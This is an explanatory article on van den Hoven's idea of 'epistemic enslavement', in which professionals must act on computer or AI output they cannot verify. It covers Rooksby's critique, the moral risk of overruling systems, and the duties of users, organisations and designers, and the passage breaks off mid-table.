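# Jeroen van den Hoven's concept of epistemic enslavement by information systems

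## What is epistemic enslavement, and where did the idea come from?

Epistemic enslavement is a term from computer ethics for the condition of people who must act on a computer system's output, have good reason to believe it, and cannot check it before they act. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven defined the term in 1998, in a chapter for a handbook on public administration. He feared that professionals in this position lose the ability to judge for themselves what is right, and therefore the ability to answer for what they do.

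In the 1990s, van den Hoven taught applied ethics and the philosophy of informatics at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He is now a University Professor at Delft University of Technology and, according to a profile by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, the scientific director of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. He also founded the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which later published the most detailed critique of his idea.

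*How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) is that critique, written by Emma Rooksby, then at the University of Western Australia. It describes the machines as expert information systems, meaning one or more computers that store, generate and retrieve information on which people base decisions. Simple systems only supply facts, while more complex ones also advise the user what to do. Air traffic controllers, pilots and police work with such systems. In one case from the 1998 chapter, French police officers shot and killed a driver after inaccurate information from a computer led them to believe the car was stolen.

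The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have acted freely. Van den Hoven's worry starts from the second condition, knowledge. If a controller clears an aircraft to land on an occupied runway, she helps to cause the collision and nobody forces her to do it, but she may have had no way of finding out that the runway was occupied.

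Her ignorance is unusual because she has a screen full of information and good reason to think it accurate. But she has no grounds of her own for believing it, other than that it appears on the screen.

### The texts of the 1990s

Van den Hoven was working on the link between knowledge and responsibility several years before he defined the term. He spent 1993–94 as a fellow at NIAS, an institute of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. In his note on that year, he lists his subjects as privacy, autonomy, responsibility and justice in an information society, and mentions a deeper understanding of how ethics relates to epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His Rotterdam dissertation, *Information technology and moral philosophy*, followed in 1995.

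Van den Hoven defined epistemic enslavement in his 1998 chapter, "Moral Responsibility, Public Office and Information Technology". The full chapter is hard to find online, so its wording here comes from later papers that quote or summarise it, mainly Rooksby's.

Van den Hoven explains the motive behind the definition in a short abstract, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*. The abstract is undated, but it came after the chapter. Southern Connecticut State University lists it in the programme of ETHICOMP 1999, a computer ethics conference held in Rome that October, and not in its list for the March 1998 meeting, which van den Hoven helped to direct in Rotterdam. The two texts are clearly related, since the abstract repeats almost word for word a phrase that Rooksby quotes from van den Hoven, about people who can no longer think for themselves about the right thing to do.

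In the abstract, van den Hoven says that computers let people do intellectual work they could not otherwise have done, and he calls this upgrading of human reasoning and decision-making "epistemic empowerment". But computers also change whom employees defer to. In a traditional organisation the authorities are persons, and as computers take over that role, employees defer to what he calls artificial authorities. This makes it harder to live up to an old ideal. Immanuel Kant held that every human being ought to think for himself, and John Stuart Mill wanted our understanding to be our own. Van den Hoven asks how much of this one can still demand of somebody in a highly computerised workplace. He answers that users may get to a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp", meaning that with the machine's help they reach decisions they could not defend without it.

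Van den Hoven locates the problem both in how users acquire their beliefs and in how they can justify them afterwards. As a remedy, he proposes in the abstract that users and professionals have a duty to maintain the conditions for responsible work.

In the same year, van den Hoven (1999) extended the worry to science, concluding in *Ethics, Social epistemics, Electronic communication and Scientific research* that the World Wide Web may compromise the reliability of information, and hence a scientist's capacity to take full moral responsibility. Reading web pages is a very different situation from working in a control tower. His general worry about thinking for oneself is evidently broader than the condition he defined in 1998, which requires much more than an unreliable source.

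### Depending on an expert

The definition has two parts, and van den Hoven took the first from work on human experts. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the observation that little of what anyone believes rests on evidence that the person has. Its opening examples include the beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, that an irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction, and that a car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding.

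In the car example, the driver has presumably heard about the carburettor from a mechanic, who has looked at the engine and has reasons for the diagnosis. The driver has only reasons to trust the mechanic, such as a good repair last year or a friend's recommendation. More generally, Hardwig holds that person A is epistemically dependent on person B if A has good reason to think that B has good reason to believe some claim *p*, but A cannot assess *p* directly. Hardwig depends on physicists in this way for the theory of relativity.

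If B really is better placed to judge, A would be foolish not to defer. Rooksby applies this to computers, arguing that a user who cannot evaluate a claim, but has good reason to believe that the system can, cannot rationally refuse to defer to the system.

Hardwig's B has reasons, and A could at least ask to hear them. A computer system in B's place has a track record instead. Saying that it "has good reason to believe" a runway is clear is at best shorthand for saying that it is usually right about runways. This difference matters little to the definition itself, but it greatly affects whether the definition identifies anything distinctive.

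### The definition and the four conditions

According to the 1998 definition, a user U is epistemically enslaved to an expert information system S if

- U is epistemically dependent on S, and
- U is narrowly embedded in an epistemic niche to which S belongs.

An epistemic niche, or artificial epistemic niche, is a computerised work setting that keeps people from testing the claims they work with. A person is narrowly embedded in one when they have no other source of knowledge to check the system against.

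Both parts are necessary to the argument. A tax clerk who cannot verify a program's calculation, but can leave the file until a specialist has looked at it, is only dependent. A controller who has learned to distrust her display is stuck in the niche but not dependent on the system, because she no longer has good reason to believe it. This is awkward for designers, because users meet the first part of the definition more easily when a system has a better record.

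Van den Hoven gives four conditions that, according to Rooksby's summary, are together sufficient for a niche. To illustrate them, suppose an air traffic controller is on duty in thick fog. Her display shows the runway as clear, and an aircraft is less than a minute from touching down.

The inscrutability condition is that nobody can monitor or keep track of what all the computers in the system are doing. The controller has no access to the processes that turn radar signals into a symbol on her screen, and even if she did, there would be far too much going on for her to follow.

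Under the pressure condition, the user has very little time, must make a decision, and cannot get extra expertise from outside the niche. The controller cannot postpone her decision, because the aircraft will land even if she does nothing, and she cannot call the software's makers.

Then there is error. Computers may contain faults, and van den Hoven lists five sources of them:

- **Flaws in the specification or world model.** The designers may have assumed that every vehicle on the airfield carries a transponder.
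- **Brittleness.** The system may cope with ordinary traffic and fail on an unusual pattern.
- **Bugs.** A programming mistake may delete a track from the screen.
- **The limits of testing and proof.** No test programme covers every combination of aircraft, weather and equipment.
- **Unpredictable behaviour when systems are joined together.** A new link to a neighbouring centre may produce faults that neither system had alone.

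The condition requires only that errors are possible. The controller may therefore be enslaved to the system even on a night when it works perfectly, because she cannot tell that night from one when it makes errors.

The opacity condition follows from the other three. Most of the traditional ways to find out who is an expert and whether an expert's opinion is reliable involve talking, such as asking for reasons, raising doubts or listening to a rival expert. Van den Hoven holds that information systems make this kind of scrutiny difficult. If a colleague had told the controller that the runway was clear, she could have asked him how he knew, but she cannot ask the display.

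If the fog lifts, the controller can see the runway from her window. She then has a reason for accepting or rejecting the system's output that does not come from the system itself, which van den Hoven's later work calls a system-independent reason. She is no longer narrowly embedded, even if she still trusts the screen.

The distinction helps classify real cases. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought Aegis gave its crew information they themselves lacked. Those captains trusted the system too much, but they were not enslaved on the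 1998 definition, because they had an identification of their own to set against the cruiser's.

Van den Hoven's later work keeps the idea of a niche but defines it more broadly. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*, credit the idea to the 1998 chapter and define niches as knowledge-intensive environments in which a technological artefact mediates a task such as diagnosis. They treat time pressure and opacity separately, as limits on what a physician can do in a niche. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, describe niches simply as highly digitised work environments. In this newer usage, a person can work in a niche and still be able to check the system, which the four conditions of 1998 were meant to rule out.

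### Is everyone enslaved to a mechanic?

Rooksby first objects that the definition is far too broad. We all assume that the building we work in will not fall down, though few of us could establish this. Most of van den Hoven's conditions hold in such cases too. We often lack the skill to cross-examine the relevant expert, who may have made a mistake we cannot detect. Only the pressure condition adds anything, so Rooksby concludes that enslavement amounts to epistemic dependence plus pressure, which is a common combination at work and elsewhere. By this standard, Rooksby would be enslaved to a mechanic, to the makers of some power tools and even to a pair of glasses. If enslavement also removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we ordinarily suppose.

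Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A car owner can usually get a second opinion before paying for the repair. Someone who doubts their glasses can walk closer to the object or ask a person with better eyesight. These people depend on experts or equipment, but they have time and other sources, so they are not narrowly embedded. Rooksby summarizes enslavement as dependence plus pressure, which includes the time pressure but omits the lack of other sources.

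It also leaves out opacity. Rooksby sets that condition aside in a footnote, arguing that it is not really separate from the other three. This is logically fair, since van den Hoven himself derives opacity from them. But opacity is the condition that best distinguishes a computer from a mechanic, because one can question a mechanic.

Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, makes this argument about physicians and machine learning, in which programs derive their own patterns from data. Funer grants that a patient may be unable to follow the medicine, but argues that the patient can still ask the physician what a recommendation is based on and judge the answer by general standards: whether there is evidence, whether the reasoning is consistent, and whether it sounds reasonable. An opaque machine-learning output comes with a claim to accuracy but no reasons to examine. If Funer is right,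 Rooksby is too quick to conclude that we cannot cross-examine experts because we lack their skill, since a lay person can learn something even from cross-examining an expert badly.

Funer is replying to London, whose view would support Rooksby's. London holds that clinical judgment is itself often opaque to others, and that medicine has long relied on treatments such as lithium without knowing how they work. On this view, a method should be judged by whether it has proved accurate. That is a good reason to use an accurate system, but a weaker reason to think its user is in the same position as a physician prescribing lithium, because a physician who cannot explain how the drug works can still say why she prescribed it to this patient.

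In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen explains the difference in terms of accountability. On the account of trust that Koskinen discusses, trust is possible only between agents whom others can hold to account, and an AI application is not an agent. Rooksby had already considered a similar argument and was not persuaded, because when ordinary equipment malfunctions, it may also be impossible to hold its designer or builder responsible for the harm.

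Rooksby has a point here. A pilot flying in cloud with a single altimeter has good reason to believe the reading, must act on it at once, has nothing to compare it with and cannot query the instrument. That comes very close to van den Hoven's description, though no expert information system is involved. The definition describes a kind of situation that can arise with or without a computer.

The reply that human experts can be questioned depends on having time to question them. Funer has in mind a consultation, where patient and physician can talk the matter through. Under van den Hoven's pressure condition, a human expert may be almost as hard to scrutinize as a machine, though there may still be time for a short question. A controller with forty seconds cannot properly examine a colleague's reasons, but she can ask whether he saw the runway himself or is reading the same screen.

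## Does a dependent user stop being responsible for the decision?

A controller who lands an aircraft on the strength of a display she cannot check may fit the definition of epistemic enslavement exactly. The definition leaves open whether she is responsible if the aircraft hits another one. Van den Hoven holds that she is not. As Rooksby reports it, his argument runs from knowledge through autonomy to responsibility:

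1. The user does not know the grounds on which the claims she accepts are true.
2. She therefore lacks intellectual autonomy.
3. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do, and she cannot fully justify her actions to others.
4. Deciding for oneself and accounting to others are part of what moral autonomy is, so she lacks moral autonomy too.
5. She therefore has no moral responsibility for disasters that result from her use of the system.

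The second step needs support. Hardwig does not know the grounds for the theory of relativity either, and it would be odd to conclude that physicists have taken away his intellectual autonomy. Van den Hoven adds two premises about belief. One is that people do not choose what to believe; few philosophers today hold the opposite view, doxastic voluntarism. The other is that operators learn in training to treat the system's model of their domain as accurate, so they take its output as true. He concludes that a user in an artificial epistemic niche has no choice but to believe the system's output.

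Even if this were right, she probably would not lose any autonomy. A controller who looks out of the window at an empty runway cannot help believing that it is empty, and nobody thinks this takes away her ability to judge. Most beliefs are involuntary in this way. The display is a problem because she cannot test the belief it gives her. That is a problem of evidence, and it would remain even if she could choose what to believe.

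### Acting on a claim without believing it

Rooksby denies that users are compelled to believe an information system. A driver usually assumes, with good reason, that the petrol gauge is accurate, but nothing forces her to believe it. Even if people cannot choose their beliefs at will, they can still doubt an instrument.

Rooksby uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance to describe what users do when they have doubts. Believing a claim means having a strong feeling that it is true, whether or not one acts on it, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not it feels true. Suppose a controller has seen a plane heading towards a runway that her display shows as clear. She believes the runway is not clear. But she knows the system is generally far more reliable than she is, and she has no time to weigh the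 evidence, so she accepts that the runway is clear and acts on it. Similarly, a market analyst may doubt a program's recommendation but carry it out because he thinks the program has more expertise than he does.

If the landing ends in a collision, the controller can argue in her defense that it was rational to defer to the system, but on Rooksby's account she cannot claim that she was compelled to.

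The weakness of the runway example is that a controller who can see the runway is not narrowly embedded. The petrol gauge example avoids this problem, since a driver who cannot look into the tank may rely on the reading and still doubt it. The controller in fog can do the same, and she can explain afterwards that she relied on the display because it is right more often than she is. This explanation is thin, because she would give the same one on a night when the display was right. But it is still a reason, so van den Hoven can make only the weaker claim that she cannot *fully* justify what she did.

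### What the French police could still choose

Rooksby argues that a user who cannot help believing a system's output may still be answerable for what she does with it. In the French police shooting, the computer gave the officers only a false report that the car was stolen, and did not recommend a course of action. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were epistemically enslaved with regard to the theft, but assumes that they could have done something less deadly than shoot. On that assumption, they are answerable for the shooting, even if nobody holds them responsible for their false belief. Rooksby leaves open whether they are also to blame.

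This draws on the philosopher Ronald Milo's account of ignorance as an excuse. In his account, ignorance excuses someone only if they could not have avoided the act given their ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance itself. The officers fail the first requirement because they could have held their fire while believing the car was stolen.

One test of how far this objection reaches is whether the action would have been acceptable if the output had been true. A stolen car does not by itself justify killing the driver, so the officers had something to answer for regardless of what the computer showed. But an empty runway does justify clearing an aircraft to land. If the display is wrong, the controller's only error is the one she took over from it, and the fact that she had discretion does not help show that she is responsible. The police case therefore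 shows that enslavement does not always excuse the user, but it does not settle whether the controller is excused. Rooksby accepts that some users are not responsible, and denies only that enslavement marks the point where responsibility stops.

In the police case, the officers had a choice but apparently no evidence of their own about the theft. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a case in which the operator has both. Security services use an opaque system to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. The operator, who must decide what happens next, sees no weapon in the video footage and takes no further action. The footage gives her a system-independent reason to hold back. Without it, she could still hold back, but she could not show that the system had made a mistake.

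A user's discretion can also be mostly formal. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss NarxCare, an American system that assigns patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Physicians formally decide whether to prescribe, but a physician who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may be legally liable and even risk losing her licence. In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, which later turned out to include her pet's medication.

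Rooksby allows for such pressure, since a user with discretion remains responsible only if they have at least one reasonable alternative. A physician could fairly argue that an option that might end her career is not reasonable. However, the constraint on her choice is legal. She is not epistemically enslaved, because she can ask the patient about the prescriptions.

### The moral risk of overruling

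*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) presents an argument from van den Hoven's earlier work on civil servants and decision support systems. The argument is that an official who depends on such a system cannot offer reasons independent of the system for disagreeing with it, and so cannot morally justify departing from it at the moment of decision. This does not depend on what the official believes.

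Pozzi and van den Hoven apply the argument to physicians. Since AI systems arguably give physicians the most advanced support available, physicians have a prima facie moral reason to follow the recommendations, which only solid independent grounds could outweigh. But in an intensive care unit, for example, a system may predict that a patient's circulation is about to fail, and the physician often cannot check the prediction against anything else in the time she has. If she acts against it, she takes a moral risk that she cannot justify at that moment. They conclude that such physicians have "very little space to think critically and take genuine moral responsibility".

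In remarks at the European Parliament in November 2023, van den Hoven (*AI and Ethics*, 2023) said that coercion, ignorance and lack of control can all be valid excuses from responsibility, as long as people have not brought them on themselves. He then described a dependence so strong that a person cannot overrule an AI system without taking an unjustifiable moral risk. That person, he said, is "effectively reduced to a component of the system".

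In 2025, Pozzi and colleagues named this "harmful epistemic dependence". It occurs when a clinician cannot critically assess an output on the spot and this inability implies a moral obligation to comply with it. This is a stronger claim than saying that she could not justify overruling the system.

The physician may privately suspect that the output is wrong, as Rooksby's controller does, and still have no reason she could give to a colleague or the patient's family, so none of this requires that she be compelled to believe it. Rooksby comes close to the same position by granting that users may have "no reasonable alternative" to accepting a system's output.

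Van den Hoven's original argument would excuse the user for doing something wrong, because she was not responsible for it. The moral risk argument instead justifies what she did, since complying was right given what she knew. If she can have a moral obligation to comply, she is still a moral agent. Losing the chance to contribute any judgment of her own is a real loss, but it is different from losing responsibility.

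This answers the objection about discretion if the system recommends an action that the user can only follow or reject, because the user then has a choice but can justify only one option. It doesn't answer the objection if the output is merely a fact, such as that a car is stolen, because there is no recommendation to comply with, and the officers could have accepted that fact and still not killed the driver.

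There is often also a middle course. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers to monitor without treatment because she can see that the patient is stable and knows the patient fears another bleed. She could reconsider and prescribe a short course, which would take the recommendation into account without fully following it. This physician has evidence that the system lacks, so she is not narrowly embedded. But middle options may exist even for someone without such evidence, and the moral risk argument hardly covers them.

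The pressure to comply can be strong even when the clinician has her own evidence. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. An endocrinologist who overrides it must document and justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the tool is right. The law may add to this pressure. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), a physician could in principle be liable for *not* using a high-performing device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis.

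### How much risk is there in overruling?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when overruling a system is likely to be a mistake. The system and its user answer the same yes/no question. The system is right 95% of the time and the user 80%. Their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely to be true.

The system is right and the user wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of cases, and the system is wrong and the user right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. So they disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, of those.

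On average, overruling the system is better only if wrongly complying is more than 0.19/0.04 = 4.75 times as bad as wrongly overruling. The table gives the same calculation for a user who can only guess and for one whose separate evidence makes her 97% reliable.

| User's own accuracy | Disagreements in which the system is right | Overruling pays if wrongly complying costs more than |
|---|---|---|
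| 50% (a guess) | 95% | 19 times as much as wrongly overruling |
| 80% | about 83% | 4.75 times as much |
| 97% | about 37% | about 0.59 times as much |

The user with separate evidence understands the system no better than the others do. But she has a good reason for her view that doesn't depend on the system, so she is more likely to be right when they disagree.

Even a user who can only guess could justify overruling the system if one mistake were much worse than the other, although she is closest to van den Hoven's enslaved user and the moral risk argument looks strong in her case. In Rooksby's runway example, wrongly complying may cause a collision, while wrongly overruling means the aircraft breaks off its approach and tries again. A collision is surely more than 4.75 times as bad as a second approach. With these numbers, a controller who thinks she has seen a plane on the runway should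 stop the landing, even though the display is probably right. If the display shows the runway as occupied and she thinks it is clear, she should comply.

Pozzi and van den Hoven ask for independent grounds. Knowing how bad each possible error would be is arguably such a ground, although it is not evidence about whether the output is true. In practice, this knowledge will not help the controller in fog very much. A real runway display should be right far more than 95% of the time. If it is right 99.99% of the time, a user who can only guess would be justified in overriding it only if wrongly trusting it were at least 9,999 times as bad as wrongly overriding it. The controller also cannot turn away every aircraft merely because displays sometimes fail.

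The assumption of independent errors favours the user. Suppose she is still right 80% of the time overall, but only half the time when the system is wrong, perhaps because the same unusual case misleads both. The system is then right in 87.5% of their disagreements, and the required cost ratio rises from 4.75 to 7.

### Is a reliable system reason enough?

Van den Hoven's original argument begins with a user who does not know the grounds for what she accepts. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, would reply that she may not need to. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses meets this standard, medical staff are justified in trusting its doses, even though nobody can follow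 how it arrived at them.

The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They also test whether results depend on artefacts of the model, check how well it has worked before, and rely on expert judgment. Durán and Jongsma argue that this is better than trying to make the algorithm transparent, because a second program that explains the first may be just as opaque.

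A system's track record gives the user a reason to accept its answers, which is a good reply to the claim that she has no grounds at all. But the record supports every output equally, including the wrong ones, so it never gives her a reason to reject a particular one. This strengthens the moral risk argument, because the more reliable the system is, the harder it becomes to justify overruling it.

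However, Durán and Jongsma do not think physicians should simply comply, because they consider a justified belief necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. They give the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups trust the result and put safety first, but one risks treating too much and the other too little, and the algorithm's result does not determine which risk is more acceptable.

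Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that physicians can remain accountable when they use systems they do not fully understand, as they already do with MRI scanners. The comparison is imperfect, because a radiologist can judge an MRI image for herself, while a bare risk score gives her much less to examine. The sepsis example is more convincing. It applies Rooksby's point about discretion to medicine and has the same limit, since it works because the output is a risk and the physician still decides on the treatment. When the output is a chemotherapy dose, it already includes most of that decision.

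Even a reliable system may also not be enough to give its user knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The system may malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high. They argue that if the doctor's belief turns out to be true, it is true partly by luck, which is incompatible with knowledge. From his perspective, the belief could easily have been false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

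This is compatible with Durán and Jongsma's view, since a belief can be justified without being knowledge. It also does not show that the doctor cannot be responsible, because doctors often have to act on probabilities and can answer for how they weighed them. He can honestly tell the patient that a usually reliable system has put her at high risk, but if Schmidt and colleagues are right, he cannot honestly say he knows that her risk is high.

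## Who must make sure that users can still judge for themselves?

A doctor who must act on an opaque cancer predictor cannot check its output while the patient waits. But he could have asked months earlier how often the system is wrong about similar patients, and his hospital or the developers could have made sure he got an answer. Van den Hoven's remedy for epistemic enslavement consists of duties like these, which apply before anyone has to make the decision.

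### Duties that come before the decision

Van den Hoven starts from the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of how the members of a group should divide responsibility for future outcomes. As Rooksby sets it out, a task responsibility for X is an obligation to see to it that X happens, and a negative task responsibility is an obligation to see to it that bringing X about does no harm. An air traffic controller has a task responsibility to get aircraft down and a negative task responsibility to avoid collisions in doing so.

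According to Goodin, whom Sattlegger and colleagues quote, people responsible for "seeing to it" that something happens must at least satisfy themselves that some process is at work that will bring it about. They must check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. So an official who must make the correct payments on Friday has not done her duty if she never looks at the payment program, even if the right sums go out by luck.

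Van den Hoven adds a meta-task responsibility, which concerns the conditions of work. A user who is responsible for X must also see to it that

- conditions make it possible for her to see to it that X comes about, and
- conditions make it possible for her to see to it that this does no harm.

The official must therefore do what she can before Friday to make sure that she will be able to meet her obligations that day. Similarly, a controller who could not tell in the fog whether her display was correct may still have to answer for starting her shift knowing that she would have no way to check it. According to Rooksby, van den Hoven concludes that enslavement is "at best a partial excuse" in such cases.

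Moral philosophers call this move tracing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) illustrate it with a drunk driver who cannot control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. They also consider a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, to which he should normally defer in a split-second emergency. He should therefore check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it. If he could have done this but did not, and is later "locked-in", he may be responsible for the collision. If he did nothing wrong, the responsibility may lie with the designers or others he had to rely on.

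The drunk driver is an easier case than the pilot, because he could have stayed sober without anyone's help, and doing so would probably have prevented the crash. A pilot who skips a check has neglected a duty, but if the check would not have found the fault, skipping it made no difference to the collision. He may deserve blame for the neglect, but hardly for the deaths. How much responsibility we can trace to an earlier time therefore depends on what the user could have found out by asking.

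### What users and designers owe

Sattlegger and colleagues quote two duties from page 106 of the 1998 chapter. The first falls on users who know that they will depend on a system and have nothing to check its output against. They should act on that output "only after an inquiry of acceptability of the system", and the effort they put into the inquiry should be proportional to the harm they could reasonably expect if the output proved inadequate. A controller must therefore inquire much more thoroughly than a clerk who issues parking permits. Read literally, the duty depends on how bad a failure would be, not on how likely it is. This is sensible because users often do not know how likely a failure is until they have inquired.

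Designers should not make it impossible for people to "live up to their obligations as users". Users should be able to work with the system while remaining morally autonomous and able to take responsibility.

Whether users can fulfil their duty depends on the designers. A hospital doctor cannot inquire into a system's error rate if the developer keeps it secret. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore hold that designers must not make such inquiry impossible or unduly difficult, and may even have a duty to make it easier.

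### Can one employee check the system?

Rooksby thinks van den Hoven asks too much of users and neglects the institutions they work for. To show why, Rooksby imagines a man whose task is to feed his dog, and who plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat. Some of the man's meta-task responsibilities are internal and concern his own capacities, such as keeping his Saturdays free and knowing which bus to catch. Others are external and concern the people and services he relies on. If his plan depends on the shop stocking chopped chicken livers, he must make sure it does. Even here, Rooksby finds the external duties far-fetched unless they require only reasonable steps.

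External duties multiply in an organisation. As Rooksby reads van den Hoven, a controller would have to make sure that the technicians, colleagues and managers she relies on, and the people they rely on in turn, all do their jobs without causing harm. Rooksby replies that a duty external to one member is internal to the group. If people have taken on a task together and one of them cannot do her part, the others must make sure that someone does it, but no particular person has to do it until the group decides who. Likewise, if the organisation has given a competent team the job of checking an information system, the controller does not need to repeat the check.

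Rooksby finds this plausible at least for a group of equals who decide together, but concedes that it may be less plausible where only some members make the decisions. Most control towers and tax offices work that way. Rooksby also admits that after a disaster there may be no obvious person to hold answerable, and calls this "a different sort of problem". For van den Hoven it is much the same problem, because he introduced meta-task responsibility to keep people answerable.

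Rooksby's two practical objections hold even in a hierarchy. The demandingness problem is that ordinary employees cannot find most of the errors van den Hoven lists. A controller may notice that the system's model of the airfield is wrong, but she is unlikely to find a programming bug or predict what will happen when two systems are connected. Even an expert would probably miss such faults, and the controller could not judge the expert's verdict.

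This last point is true, but consulting an expert still helps a little. The controller can talk to an inspector before her shift, when she has time to ask questions and so is not narrowly embedded. Once she is on duty, though, she cannot tell from the inspector's approval, or from a good track record, when the display is wrong.

The "source of the error" problem arises because information systems carry both human input and computer-generated results, and the user often cannot tell them apart. A junior official who must ensure her information is accurate may therefore have to find out whether her superiors have distorted it. Rooksby considers this especially onerous and argues that one cannot automatically hold people accountable for failing to do the impossible.

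### The organisation's part

Rooksby proposes that the group should first hold the meta-task responsibility and then assign it to particular people, aiming for good results and a fair distribution. These people should get extra time for it, and staff should get more training in the systems they use. Rooksby also points out that hardly anyone spends all their working hours in an epistemic niche. In quieter hours, employees can reflect on their work, notice odd system behaviour or needless time pressure, and report it. Rooksby suggests internal ombudsmen, open-door policies and anonymous complaints centres for cases in which the organisation has failed to act.

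A simple economic argument also supports putting the group first. Suppose that 100 clerks each make 100 decisions a year with the same program, that 1% of the decisions are wrong, and that each error costs somebody €2,000. An inquiry has a one in four chance of finding a fault that causes half of the errors. Each clerk makes one wrong decision a year, so if she counts only her own decisions, the inquiry is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €250. For the whole office it is worth €25,000. If every clerk spends €250 on her own inquiry, the office spends €25,000 on 100 superficial checks when the same money could fund one thorough one.

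But an organisation can ignore what its employees find. Sattlegger and colleagues recount that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants raised concerns with their managers about a harmful fraud procedure, but nobody resolved those concerns. A channel for complaints is of little use unless somebody has a duty to act on them.

Van den Hoven and his co-authors would also question whether a group can hold a moral duty. In their 2022 paper, they hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, although people who represent an organisation may be responsible in their official role. On this view, "the group must check the system" means that certain managers must get someone to check it. Rooksby's practical advice is largely unchanged, but a manager who assigns the duty to nobody has already failed in her own duty.

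The designers' duty became more prominent in van den Hoven's later work, and Rooksby's critique does not discuss it. Sattlegger and colleagues assign the core meta-task responsibility to developers and higher management, who must make sure that the end user can use an algorithm responsibly. In the payments example, "relevant others" must help ensure that the official can do her job on Friday, and must not prevent it. Pozzi and van den Hoven similarly give designers a "second-order responsibility" to make a physician's epistemic niche suitable for autonomous and responsible work. Physicians share this responsibility, individually and collectively.

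These papers largely answer the complaint that van den Hoven leaves everything to the user. They also ease the demandingness problem, since developers know far more than a clerk about how they built and tested a system. They help less with the source of the error. A designer can label which entries came from a person and which from a calculation, but users cannot tell from the label that a superior has entered something false. Saying that physicians "share" the responsibility also does not settle how much each of them must do, which Rooksby wants the organisation to decide.

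### Warnings that an output may be wrong

In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) propose more specifically that designers give users information that counts against a wrong output, which philosophers call a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that the output is unreliable in this case, whether or not it is true.

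They borrow formal definitions from the philosopher Kotzen. Let H be a hypothesis, E the system's output in its favour, and D the new information. D is a rebutting defeater if it makes H less likely both with and without the output:

p(H | E and D) < p(H | E), and p(H | D) < p(H).

D is an undercutting defeater if it reduces how much the output E confirms the hypothesis H. Kotzen prefers to measure confirmation by the logarithm of p(E | H) / p(E | not-H), the ratio of the output's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if it is false.

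A recruiter's system rates a candidate as unsuitable. Half of all candidates are unsuitable, and the system gives this rating to 90% of them and to 10% of the suitable ones. The ratio of these two rates is 9, so the probability that this candidate is unsuitable is 90%. The recruiter then learns that the candidate's background is unlike anything in the training data, and that for such people the rates are 60% and 40%. This undercutting defeater lowers the ratio to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. If she instead receives an independent reference of a kind that suitable candidates get three times as often as unsuitable ones, she has a rebutting defeater, and the probability falls from 90% to 75%.

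Both kinds of defeater weaken the moral risk argument against overruling the system. Without a defeater, the recruiter should overrule it only if wrongly rejecting a candidate is more than 9 times as bad as wrongly accepting one. With the reference, the threshold is 3, and with the warning about the training data it is 1.5. The warning, which is the undercutting defeater, lowers the threshold more in this example even though it gives her no reason to think that the candidate is suitable.

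To find useful defeaters, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend a method from engineering called failure mode and effects analysis, in which designers list the ways a product might fail, how likely and serious each failure is, and what could prevent it. They distinguish five reasons why an output may mislead the user:

| Reason | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
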